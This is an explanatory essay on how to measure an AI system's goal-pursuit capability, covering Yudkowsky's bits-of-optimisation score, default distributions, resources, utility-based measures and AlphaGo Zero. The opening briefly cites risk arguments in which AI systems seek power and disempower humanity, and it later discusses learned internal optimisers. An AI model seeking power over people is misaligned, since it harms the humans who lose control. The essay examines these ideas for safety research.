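# Measuring how well an AI system pursues goals, and how that differs from how well it was trained

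## What the phrase claims and what it leaves unsaid

Goal-pursuit capability is how well the outcomes a system brings about serve the goal it is pursuing, under stated conditions. A person, a company or a chess program can have it to some degree. The concept is used mostly in AI safety, which studies how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent that. Many arguments in the field include some version of the premise that people will eventually build AI systems that are significantly better than humans at pursuing goals.

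The capability premise is usually paired with a premise about what the goals are. The argument in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an accessible statement from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, starts with companies building systems with long-term goals and ends with those systems seeking power and possibly disempowering humanity. The wording of the capability premise varies a good deal. Richard Ngo's version, quoted in *Commentary on AGI Safety From First Principles*, concerns agents "much more intelligent than humans" whose goals conflict with ours. Every version makes a comparison, but goal pursuit has no standard measure as height does.

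Saying that a system pursues goals well is also different from saying that it was trained well, though the two claims are easily confused. Training adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network to improve some score. A network that sorts photographs may be trained so well that it makes very few errors, without pursuing any goal.

### Five blanks

The premise describes a definite quantity only once someone has specified the goals, the default outcome to compare against, the resources available, the humans used for comparison, and the unit of measurement.

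Published versions of the argument differ on the goals. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, counts an AI system as superhuman if it can match every human at nearly all tasks and do much better than people at some of them. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, as summarised in *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, requires only that the systems outperform the best humans on some set of tasks. A system could easily meet Carlsmith's condition and fail the other. The goal can be unclear even in a single board game. If a program gets the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by fifty, its record of victories is poor evidence of how well it would pursue the goal of winning by as much as possible. The word "pursuing" is also unclear. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* argues that "goal-directedness" is a vague concept,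 and that the sort favoured by economic pressure may not imply a drive to control everything.

The measurement also depends on the default, which is what would have happened if the system were absent or did nothing purposeful. A thermostat set to 20 degrees gets no credit on a day when the house would have stayed at 20 degrees anyway. People often set the default without noticing. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that people give little credit to a solution that looks obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would hardly ever find it. A mediocre machine therefore looks stupid compared with the "obvious" answer and remarkable compared with random behaviour, and neither impression is mistaken because each uses a different default.

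Resources matter because almost any goal gets easier with more time, money or computing power. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) consider two agents that are equally able to get what they want, though one uses far more resources. It seems odd to call them equally intelligent. It also matters which resources are counted. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Its programmers built it once, but the machine had to work through every game afresh. Anyone comparing a program with a person has to decide whether to count the resources used to design and train the program, and if so, whether to count the person's twenty years of study as well.

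The phrase "better than humans" doesn't specify which humans, or how many. Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, as quoted in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, refers to exceeding human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, but doesn't specify whether the human is typical or exceptional. The AI Impacts definition is stricter than it looks. It requires a system to match any human at nearly everything, which no single person could do, because the best person at one task is rarely the best at another. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes a separate, higher level at which one AI system is as capable as all of human civilisation. "Better than humans" could describe a system at that level or one that is merely better than a competent professional, even though the two differ enormously in capability.

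The remaining word, "significantly", needs a unit. Rating points work for games and money works for trading, but neither unit works for both. The risk arguments may not need a common unit. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to one of Bostrom's critics, argues that Bostrom's case never assumes intelligence is a well-defined single number, and that he used equations with such a number only as an illustration. This seems a fair defence of Bostrom, but it means readers can't use the equations to work out how far a given system is from the dangerous level.

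A fully specified claim might be that a certain program, running on stated hardware with five seconds a move, beats the strongest professional at Go in nine games out of ten, while random legal play would win almost none. People could test this claim by having the two play, but it is much too narrow to support a conclusion about the fate of humanity. It is hard to specify the claim broadly enough to support such a conclusion while keeping it measurable.

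### Four things called "optimisation power"

Writers often use "optimisation power" as a technical name for this ability, but they mean four different things by it. In Yudkowsky's post, it is how unlikely an outcome at least as good would be if nothing were steering towards it. Muehlhauser and Salamon use it for a system's standing ability to get results across a wide range of environments. In Bostrom's account of how quickly machine intelligence might grow, it is the effort that people, and later perhaps the machine, put into making a system smarter. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use it for the selection that training performs among a network's possible behaviours, though they allow that the trained network may also do some selecting.

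"Optimisation power" can describe an outcome, a system, a research effort or a training run. Confusing these meanings can lead to misuse of Bostrom's equation, which sets the rate of change in intelligence equal to optimisation power divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to make the system smarter. A reader who takes the term from Yudkowsky's post and uses the improbability of a chess victory as the numerator gets a meaningless number. A high score for a system does not establish that much effort is going into improving it, or that more effort would help.

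In a 2014 forum post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, a reader complained that neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky had defined the term, and called Bostrom's equation empty because it explains one vague quantity by others just as vague. The complaint is stronger against Bostrom, because Yudkowsky does give a definition, which is the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divided by the number of all possible outcomes. This definition makes two large assumptions, that the outcomes can be ranked and that there is a way to count them, and it defines a different quantity from the one in Bostrom's equation.

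The vocabulary is still unsettled. *Optimization*, a reference page from Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, uses "optimisation power" only for optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. It also notes that researchers define optimisation itself in different ways.

### A Go program and its parts

A real system makes it easier to keep these things apart. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone and reached a superhuman level. Its training process produced a network, and the program combines that network with a tree search. Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe the program in plain terms in *AlphaGo Zero*, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives the technical account.

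The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how likely the current player is to win. The tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. It follows a promising line of play from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search passes the result back along the line, so that each move's score becomes the average of the evaluations found beyond it. After many repetitions, the program favours the moves the search has visited most. This search is a hand-designed planner because people at DeepMind wrote the procedure, which runs around a trained network.

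The training process, also called the base optimiser, began with a network untrained in Go. The program played against itself, using the tree search to choose its moves. Gradient descent then changed the network's weights in many small steps, each in a direction that reduced error. These changes brought the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates of the chance of winning closer to the actual results. A better network made the search stronger, which produced better games for the next round of training.

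A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to pick an action in each situation. AlphaGo Zero contains at least two policies. One plays the move the network rates most probable, without looking ahead. The other runs the search and plays the move it recommends, and is usually much stronger. We therefore can't say how good AlphaGo Zero is at Go without specifying which policy it uses.

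Training could also, in principle, produce search that nobody designed, by shaping part of a network's arithmetic into a procedure that compares options and picks the one with the best score. Hubinger and colleagues coined the term "mesa-optimiser" for a learned internal optimiser of this kind. On their definition, which others dispute, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through some set of possibilities for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimiser in this sense, because although it keeps water in reliably, the person who designed it did the searching. They also think it plausible that a network trained to play chess well with no outside planner would have to learn something like a tree search.

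Suppose three Go programs win equally often against the same opponents. The first is a thoroughly trained network that plays its immediate choice without searching at all. The second has a weaker network and makes up the difference with a hand-designed tree search. The third has no outside planner, but its network has learned to search internally. Real programs come close to the first two cases. AlphaGo Zero's network without its search was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, an earlier DeepMind program that did search.

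Scores cannot distinguish the three programs as long as the conditions stay fixed. If each program gets ten times as long to think, the one with the tree search can examine more positions and should improve, while the two bare networks do a fixed amount of computation and gain nothing. Unusual positions might distinguish the bare networks from each other. Training has to prepare rules of thumb for every position that could come up, whereas a search only has to deal with the one on the board, so Hubinger and colleagues expect search to cope better in very varied environments. They support this hypothesis with a simple model, not an experiment.

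*Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a forum summary of another writer's idea, distinguishes between working out the best option at run time and evaluating a function that training has already fixed. It treats these as ends of a spectrum, with humans somewhere in between. AlphaGo Zero is certainly a mixture, because its network learned by imitating the search. Part of what looks like trained intuition is therefore the stored results of earlier searches.

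### Ranking outcomes and valuing them

Measuring any of this requires a way to judge how good an outcome is. Someone waiting for a parcel might prefer to get it today rather than tomorrow, and tomorrow rather than never. This is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. It is enough for judging what finally happened, but often not for choosing a plan. If a van is certain to deliver tomorrow, while a motorcycle courier has an even chance of delivering today or losing the parcel, the ordering does not determine which to hire.

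A utility function adds the missing information by assigning a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a plan is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. If today is worth 10, tomorrow 8 and never 0, the courier scores ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 and the van scores 8, so the van is the better plan. For someone with an urgent deadline, tomorrow might be worth only 3. The courier would then be the better plan, by 5 to 3, even though the outcomes are still ranked in the same order.

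The zero point and scale of these numbers are arbitrary. Doubling the first set and adding 7 gives 27, 23 and 7, and the van still scores higher than the courier, now by 23 to 17. The van's score has gone from 1.6 times the courier's to about 1.35 times, although nothing about the parcel or the person has changed. "Sixty per cent more utility" therefore doesn't measure anything, and a claim that a system does "twice as well" as a human needs agreed reference points before it means much.

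The problem doesn't show up in Go, because a game has only two outcomes, a win or a loss. Any utility function that values a win above a loss ranks policies the same way, by their chance of winning. Most goals discussed in arguments about AI have many possible outcomes, and the utilities assigned to them can determine which of two systems ranks higher.

The measurement starts with one outcome and one goal. It scores the outcome first by how improbable it would be by default, then by how much better it is than the default. The next steps are to establish that the system was pursuing the goal, average over many goals, compare the system with people, and put the results on one scale. The last step is to examine how much of the ability came from training, from a planner, or from search inside the network.

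## Scoring one outcome by how improbable it was

The measure Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 needs a preference ordering and a default distribution, which gives each outcome its probability under the default. To score an outcome, take every outcome that ranks at least as high, including the one that happened, and add up their default probabilities. The total is the chance that things would have turned out this well anyway. Its negative base-two logarithm is the score, in bits of optimisation:

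bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one that happened)

Each additional bit means that the default chance of doing so well is half as large.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 forum post that reviews several such proposals, gives an example in which someone achieves the second best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely by default, the chance of doing at least that well is 2/8, or one in four, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because every outcome is at least that good. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

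The logarithm keeps the numbers readable. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that it would take far more than a trillion random shuffles of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets scores for unrelated tasks be added. If the default chance of doing as well is one in four on one task and one in eight on another, the chance of doing as well on both is one in thirty-two, and the scores of 2 and 3 bits add to 5.

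Most actions have uncertain results, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by averaging the bits of its possible outcomes, weighting each outcome by its probability under that action. An action with an even chance of the best outcome (3 bits) or the fourth best (1 bit) averages 2 bits, the same as getting the second best for certain. Averaging is a convention, because a preference ordering doesn't imply that these two actions are equally good, just as it couldn't settle the choice between the van and the motorcycle courier.

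### What a blind pick scores

A system that makes no effort usually scores above zero. Suppose someone picks one of the eight outcomes at random. From the best outcome to the worst, the possible scores are 3, 2, 1.42, 1, 0.68, 0.42, 0.19 and 0 bits. Each is equally likely, so the average is about 1.09 bits. With a very large number of equally likely outcomes, the average approaches 1.44 bits. A system that reliably brought about the worst outcome would score zero, which is below the average for a random pick.

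Other measures define zero differently. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) measures an agent's optimising power with a number that is never negative and is zero when the agent leaves the initial probabilities unchanged, so the blind pick scores zero. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives 0 to an agent that performs only as well as uniformly random actions, and a negative number to one that does worse.

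The discrepancy hardly matters for one large score, because the chance of reaching at least 20 bits by luck is less than one in a million. But it adds up over many small scores. A hundred blind picks from eight options would total about 109 bits on average, which could be mistaken for a very impressive result. Subtracting the blind average from each score before adding them corrects this.

The score also seems insufficient on its own as evidence of an optimiser. The evidence depends on how probable the actual result would be both with and without an optimiser, and the score covers only the case without one. Yudkowsky describes the score as how surprised an observer would be if no optimisation were going on, and suggests that it feeds directly into Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. A commenter on his post objected that this repeats a well-known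 mistake about p-values in statistics. Suppose any optimiser in a certain situation would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence that there is no optimiser, even though the default chance of doing so well is only 1 in 1,024.

### Choosing the default

The score depends on the default distribution, and there are several plausible ways to choose one. Suppose a small self-steering boat goes down a river that splits into eight channels, only one of which leads to the harbour, and the boat arrives there. If we treat the eight channels as equally likely, the arrival scores 3 bits. If we instead compare the boat with one drifting with its rudder untouched, the score is 1 bit, because the current carries half of all drifting boats into the harbour. If we compare it with a boat whose rudder jerks at random, the score is 6 bits, because most such boats run aground and only one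 in sixty-four reaches the harbour.

Treating all states as equally likely is the simplest choice, and Yudkowsky suggests plain counting when the outcomes are discrete and finite in number. But the score then depends on how many states someone decided to count. For example, a program that has to display the smallest number it can, and displays zero, scores about 33 bits on a ten-digit display and about 66 on a twenty-digit display, though the task is no harder. One of Yudkowsky's commenters complained that the measure seemed to depend more on the size of the problem space than on anything else. Plain counting also fails when outcomes vary continuously, as temperatures and distances do. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore uses a default distribution throughout, and interprets it as beliefs about what would happen if the agent didn't act, or took some default action.

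A reader's comment on that post illustrates the difficulty with a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. If every possible state of the world counts equally, having a taco is just as rare a state in either place, so both people get the same score. A default fitted to the surroundings should fix this, but it has to be the right one. A person who does nothing gets no taco in Berkeley either, so comparing each person with someone sitting still gives both a very high score. Random behaviour works better as a default. If wandering aimlessly with a full wallet produced a taco one time in sixty-four in Berkeley and one time in a billion in the desert, the scores would be 6 bits and 30 bits. But estimating those probabilities already involves working out which task is harder. The reader expects that a correct default exists, but thinks that finding it is basically the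 entire problem.

Removing the system can also give a perverse answer. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Daniel Filan challenges definitions on which a system optimises for a goal only if the goal does better than it would with the system absent or scrambled. He imagines playing Go fairly well while the champion Shin Jinseo stands behind him, unnoticed. If Filan vanished or began to play terribly, Shin would take over and be more likely to win. Filan therefore fails the definition, even though he is thinking hard about how to win. A score in bits has the same problem. If Shin would win 99 games in 100, a win by Filan scores about 0.01 bits, whether the default removes him or replaces his moves with noise.

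A reply to Filan's post argues that the example conflates two goals. If Filan wants his side to win by any means, then failing to step aside for Shin is a shortcoming and the low score is fair. If he wants to win by his own play, Shin's victories don't count as successes, and removing Filan leaves no chance of success. This distinction helps, but it seems harsh to mark Filan down for not stepping aside when he couldn't have known Shin was there. The reply concedes this and suggests calculating the probabilities from the agent's own beliefs, which someone would first have to extract from the agent. In a practical test, it is easier to keep Shin out of the room in both the default and the real game, but the tester must then decide which parts of the surroundings to hold fixed.

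The score also depends on what the observer already believes. Someone who knows that the boat on the river has an excellent navigator expects it to reach the harbour, so its arrival would score almost nothing. To get a sensible baseline, the observer has to ignore the navigator but still account for the current, the hull and the rudder. That is easy enough when the navigator is a separate box that someone can unplug. In general, the observer must first decide what counts as part of the agent, so the measure works better for checking an agent that someone has already identified than for finding agents.

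Several readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* took this worry further. One argued that an observer who knew everything would never be surprised, so nothing would count as an optimiser for that observer. The reply in the same discussion was that the surprise is hypothetical, meaning how surprising the result would be if no optimiser had been present. An observer can work that out even while knowing that one was present, so knowledge doesn't make optimisation disappear. The score still depends partly on the observer, because two well-informed people can imagine the optimiser's absence in different ways.

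### Easy problems with high scores

Even with an agreed default, a high score may reflect very little ability. Shane Legg, a machine intelligence researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, made this point in comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 posts. A tiny target in an enormous space is easy to hit if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope leading to the best point. A larger target in a smaller space may be out of reach in practice if that structure is missing or misleading. Legg concluded that a very simple algorithm on very modest hardware could get an enormous score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

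A commenter on another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), gave a clear example. One task is to output ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The other task is to output ten million binary digits that play as a pleasant song when a computer reads them as an MP3 file. Vastly more sequences qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though this task is much harder than the first, which takes only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program that solves it. A searcher who could only submit random sequences and learn whether each passed would find the first task harder. That is true, but such a searcher is an odd standard for judging systems that can use a task's structure.

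Legg remarked that only a strong believer in the "no free lunch" theorems could deny his objection. These theorems are about searching for the best value of an unknown function. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) summarises them as showing that no algorithm outperforms any other on average if all functions with the same histogram are equally probable. Functions have the same histogram when they contain the same values in a different arrangement. Under that assumption, a search could not follow a slope towards better values, and the size of the target would settle how hard it was to hit. The paper argues against the assumption and suggests a different distribution, under which some algorithms do better than others. Legg's objection stands for most problems people care about, because they have structure. For example, two delivery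 routes that differ by a single turn usually have similar lengths.

The same complaint can be made about time. In the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 forum post by Stuart Armstrong, one reader argued that exhaustive search, which tries every option, gets the highest possible score. Armstrong answered that the measure applies to outcomes a system actually achieves. If someone is going to smash an AI system after a year unless it has produced something, and it spends the year searching without finishing, it scores zero. The reader replied that the same search would then get one score after ten minutes and another after ten years. Armstrong agreed, but said this is not a problem if the score belongs to a particular system, including its code, its hardware and the power available. The definition fails only if someone wants to score an algorithm in the abstract.

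The time limit strongly affects the score. Suppose a problem has 2⁴⁰ possible answers, about 1.1 trillion, all equally likely by default and each with a different quality. A program that tests a million answers a second and keeps the best will finish in about thirteen days with the full 40 bits. If it stops after ten minutes, it will have tested 600 million answers, and its best will score about 30 bits on average. Each doubling of the time adds roughly one bit. Blind search is therefore a useful baseline once the time or number of tests is fixed. A program that reached 40 bits after testing only a thousand answers would be using a much cleverer method, since a thousand blind tests yield about 11 bits.

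Even with a fixed budget, tasks of very different difficulty can get the same score, as another reader of Armstrong's post showed by comparing subtraction with Boolean satisfiability. The subtraction task is to find the number y that makes x + y equal to a given z. A Boolean formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the satisfiability task is to find values for the variables that make the whole formula true. A pocket calculator can subtract, but nobody knows a fast method that solves every satisfiability problem, and such a method would also quickly solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Yet if each task has only one right answer, fifty binary digits long, a system that solves either one within a minute scores 50 bits.

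Yudkowsky generally answers such objections by saying that they concern effort, which he wasn't trying to measure. In the discussion under *Measuring Optimization Power*, he says that measuring impressiveness would require a more complicated construction. This answer defends the definition but makes it somewhat less useful. Legg pointed out that Yudkowsky had offered the number as a way to quantify the power of a mind, so something with a very high score ought to be a powerful mind. It seems best to treat the score as describing a single result, and to infer ability only from results on many different problems. A subtraction program would soon fail on such a series, but choosing the problems and averaging over them raises other difficulties.

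Armstrong's post also objects that the measure ignores how much better a solution is. A solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human solution but only slightly better, and an AI system that found it would be nothing to fear. Some of his readers replied that the problem was at fault, not the measure. Suppose the value of a solution runs from 0 to 1, and half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99. One bit is then enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. A low score can also accompany a large gain. Yudkowsky's post mentions a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If the switch is equally likely to be in either position, setting it correctly scores a single bit. The readers are right that the measure is working as designed, but Armstrong was asking how much an AI system could change, and that can't be determined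 from rarity alone. Measures that use the size of the gain need a utility function. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) tried to build such measures and reported largely negative results.

### Wealth, and dividing by resources

The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes this quantity from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Someone with ten million dollars who wants a house by a lake within the month can have one, while a skilled negotiator with no savings probably can't. Including the money in the default partly answers this question. If a person spending the same fortune at random would end up with such a house one time in a thousand, the purchase scores about 10 bits. If a penniless person acting at random would get one only one time in a billion, the score against that default is 30 bits, 20 of which reflect the bank balance. One of Yudkowsky's readers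 suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since the buyer of a phone pays for its engineers' work, but even if so, the intelligence belongs to the engineers.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. "Cross-domain" excludes a system like Deep Blue, which plays formidable chess but can't do anything else. "Efficient" is meant to keep wealth from counting as intelligence, and he first suggested dividing the bits by the resources used.

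Hanson thought that dividing by resources made little sense, and Yudkowsky largely conceded. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compares a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetic operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky says they may not be equally well designed, and guesses that the second is better. Bits are logarithmic, so an 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller than a 40-bit target, while doubling the number of operations in a blind search adds only one bit. Dividing also gives misleading results when very little work is done. Picking blindly from eight outcomes takes three coin tosses and yields 1.09 bits on average, which makes it billions of times more efficient per operation than either mind.

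Dividing by resources also requires adding them into a single total, which takes a rate of exchange between processor time, memory, money and data. Economists normally take such rates from market prices. Yudkowsky objects that this leaves the valuing to whoever trades in the market, and that it can't help with measuring the intelligence of a whole economy, because the economy sets the prices. Knowledge is especially hard to price, because two copies of the same file are worth about as much as one, and an essay that draws on a thousand memories doesn't use any of them up.

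Hanson proposed a production function instead, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. One could then ask how much the output rises when a single input increases and the rest stay fixed. This avoids the single total, but somebody still has to measure the output and decide which features count as intelligence. Yudkowsky eventually called his division "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources, and acknowledged that he might have to settle for a partial ordering. On a partial ordering, a system that does better than another with the same resources ranks higher. If one system uses more memory and the other more time, there may be no answer as to which is more efficient.

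Despite those limits, the score is useful for comparing results on one goal, with one default and one budget. Suppose two programs each get an hour on the same computer to draw up a timetable for the same school, with a fixed rule for ranking timetables and random timetables as the default. If one result scores 20 bits and the other 30, a random timetable is about a thousand times less likely to match or beat the second than the first. Anyone could check the lower figure by generating several million random timetables and counting those at least as good. Checking the higher figure would take billions, and a score of 200 bits would be far beyond direct counting, which is one reason Yudkowsky treats the measure as an ideal to approximate for most real problems.

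## Counting how much better the outcome was

A score in bits depends only on how the outcomes rank, so the worse of two choices can score higher. The 2023 sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example with three outcomes that are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Suppose the outcomes of a hand injury are no use of the hand, nearly full use, and full use. One treatment guarantees nearly full use. Its expected utility is 3, and it scores 0.58 bits because the default chance of doing at least that well is two in three. Another treatment has an equal chance of full use and no use. Its expected utility is 2, but it scores 0.79 bits on average.

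The gamble is worse than no treatment, which has an expected utility of about 2.33. No treatment averages 0.72 bits, and subtracting that baseline from each score doesn't help, because the treatment that improves the outcome then gets −0.14 bits and the gamble, which worsens it, gets +0.07.

The order comes out wrong because averaging bits treats them as utilities. Nearly full use is three quarters of the way from the worst outcome to the best in utility, but only 37 per cent of the way in bits (0.58 out of 1.58), so an even chance of the best outcome scores higher. For the same reason, Yudkowsky's score can't distinguish an investor who wants to maximise dollars from one who wants to maximise the logarithm of dollars. This example comes from a reader of *How to measure optimisation power*.

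### Six requirements

The sequel sets out what a better measure would have to do. The measure takes in the default probabilities, the probabilities under some action, and a utility function, and returns a number. There are six formal requirements:

- Continuity: a small change in the probabilities or utilities changes the score only slightly.
- Rescaling: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
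- Shifting: adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
- Zero: an action with the same expected utility as the default scores zero.
- Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
- Linearity: if someone chooses between two actions at random, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by the chance of choosing each.

The rescaling and shifting properties are included because the unit and zero point of utility are arbitrary. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) requires the same two properties in a measure of how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. Linearity comes from an analogy with information theory, in which the entropy of a source is the average information in its messages.

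Yudkowsky's score passes on rescaling, shifting and linearity and fails the other three, including continuity. For example, if the value of nearly full use of the hand rises from 3 towards 4, the score for full use stays at 1.58 bits until the two outcomes tie, then drops straight to 0.58.

One reader of the sequel doubted that the zero and monotonicity requirements were reasonable. Someone who wants money could take a menial job, or could rob a passer-by, get away with it and end up with less than the job would pay. The robbery may well be harder, but strict monotonicity gives it the lower score. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit. That seems right for a measure of how well a system pursues its goal, though it means the score doesn't measure difficulty.

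### What the requirements leave

By the sequel's Proposition 1, a measure meeting all six requirements is expected utility with a chosen zero and unit. The proof starts from linearity. Let s(x) be the score for an action that guarantees outcome x. Every action is a random mixture of such guaranteed outcomes, so by linearity its score must be the average of s, weighted by the action's probabilities.

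Strict monotonicity then forces this average to rank actions exactly as expected utility does. Two actions with equal expected utility must also get equal scores. If they didn't, a tiny improvement to the lower-scoring one would make it the better action while leaving it with the lower score. In the hand example, a gamble with three chances in four of full use and one in four of none has expected utility ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 0 = 3, the same as nearly full use for certain. It follows that

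s(nearly full) = ¾ s(full) + ¼ s(none)

The scores for the best and worst outcomes therefore determine the score for the one in between. The same reasoning works for any number of outcomes, which means that s can differ from utility only in its zero and its unit. This is a standard part of the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. The default has to score zero, and that settles the zero point:

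score = (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default) / unit

The unit is a positive number that may depend on the default and the utility function, but not on the action. To satisfy the rescaling and shifting requirements, it has to double when all utilities double and stay the same when the same amount is added to all of them. Any formula of this form meets the six requirements, provided the unit varies continuously.

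Continuity needs one exception, for a person who is indifferent between all outcomes. By the rescaling requirement, scaling every utility down towards zero leaves the score unchanged. But when the utilities reach zero, the person is indifferent and every action must score zero. No measure can be continuous at that point and strictly monotonic elsewhere, so the proposition has to exclude this case.

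One simple unit is the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes, which is 4 in the hand example. The guaranteed treatment then scores 0.17 and the gamble scores −0.08, so they are now in the right order. For a given goal and default, any other permitted unit would multiply both scores by the same factor, so none of these measures adds anything to expected utility when comparing actions.

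Plenty of measures meet the six requirements, so it is slightly misleading that the sequel presents this as an impossibility result. The six conflict with a seventh requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly, as information does for probability. Nobody has defined this requirement precisely enough to prove that it can't be met. A unit that depends on the default in some subtle way might still be interesting, and the sequel calls its result only moderately strong evidence against this. The proposition also doesn't rule out measures that break one of the six.

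When systems pursue different goals, the choice of unit can change which one scores higher. Suppose one system raises its chance of winning a game from 50 per cent to 100, and another raises its chance of winning a different game from 1 per cent to 41. If the unit is the gap between winning and losing, the first system gains 0.5 and the second 0.4. A reader of *mathematical measures of optimization power*, a 2012 post by the researcher Alex Altair, suggested dividing by a standard deviation, which measures spread. In standard deviations of the default outcomes, the first system gains 1 and the second about 4. The six requirements give no reason to prefer either unit, so they can't determine which system did better.

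### Giving up one requirement

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* presents a variant of Yudkowsky's measure that replaces the default probability of doing at least as well with the share of default expected utility that comes from doing at least as well, with the worst outcome's utility set to zero. In the hand example, full use accounts for 4/7 of default expected utility and scores 0.81 bits. Full and nearly full use together account for all of it, so nearly full use scores 0, the same as no use. The guaranteed treatment therefore scores 0, while the gamble averages 0.40 bits. The variant violates strict monotonicity, as the original measure does.

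The variant's score also depends on outcomes that can't happen, which it shouldn't. Adding an impossible outcome worth −100 raises the score for full use from 0.81 bits to 1.56. The post incorrectly says that a terrible impossible outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but under its own formula the score rises towards Yudkowsky's 1.58.

Altair's 2012 proposal drops the requirement that the score stay the same when a constant is added to every utility. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. He also wanted steady optimisation to mean exponential growth in expected utility, because he thought it natural for optimisers to improve themselves. He tentatively chose the rate of change of expected utility divided by its absolute value. For a single action, this becomes the gain over the default divided by the absolute value of the default's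 expected utility. The guaranteed hand treatment scores 0.29. Adding 10 to every utility cuts the score to 0.05, even though the patient's preferences haven't changed. Subtracting 7/3 from every utility instead leaves the score undefined, because the default's expected utility becomes zero.

Altair noticed the problem and suggested that utility might have a natural zero after all. A system with no resources can't do anything, so he proposed treating that state as zero utility for every optimiser. This is hard to accept for goals in general, because someone who only wants a certain forest to stay standing may get that while owning nothing. One of his readers rejected the demand for exponential growth, arguing that expected utility should grow exponentially only if optimisation power is growing.

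Another approach translates utility into bits directly. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable things, using −log₂ of the probability as the length in bits. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, showed that any utility function over a finite set of outcomes can be turned into a set of probabilities for such a code. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a version in which each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. For the hand, the weights are 1, 8 and 16, so the probabilities are 4, 32 and 64 per cent, and the descriptions are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits long. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average length of the outcome's description.

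This puts the treatments in the right order. Compared with the default, the guaranteed treatment lowers the number of bits by 0.67 and the gamble raises it by 0.33. But these are just the differences in expected utility, so they depend on the unit chosen for utility, and doubling all the utilities doubles them. Wentworth's result therefore can't provide a natural unit, though it may be useful in other ways, since it lets us describe any such goal as making the world resemble a particular model.

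### Least disturbance

The sequel's most promising proposal, from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, drops linearity. It starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the default probabilities, regardless of any goal. It then counts only the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility as the action did.

The sequel measures disturbance with the KL divergence. If p is the default and p′ is another set of probabilities, the score is the smallest possible value of

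Σ p(x) log₂(p(x) / p′(x))

among all p′ whose expected utility is at least as high as the action's. Suppose a system raises the chance of success from 50 per cent to 90. With only two outcomes, no smaller change would do as well, so the score is

½ log₂(0.5 / 0.9) + ½ log₂(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits

With three outcomes, the smallest disturbance that reaches the same expected utility may look quite different from what the action did. The guaranteed hand treatment puts all the probability on nearly full use. But the default could also reach an expected utility of 3 by moving a sixth of the probability from no use to full use, which makes the chances 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This is the smallest disturbance that suffices, so the treatment scores 0.14 bits. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is minus the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back to the default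 level. The gamble scores about −0.02, so the measure ranks the treatments correctly.

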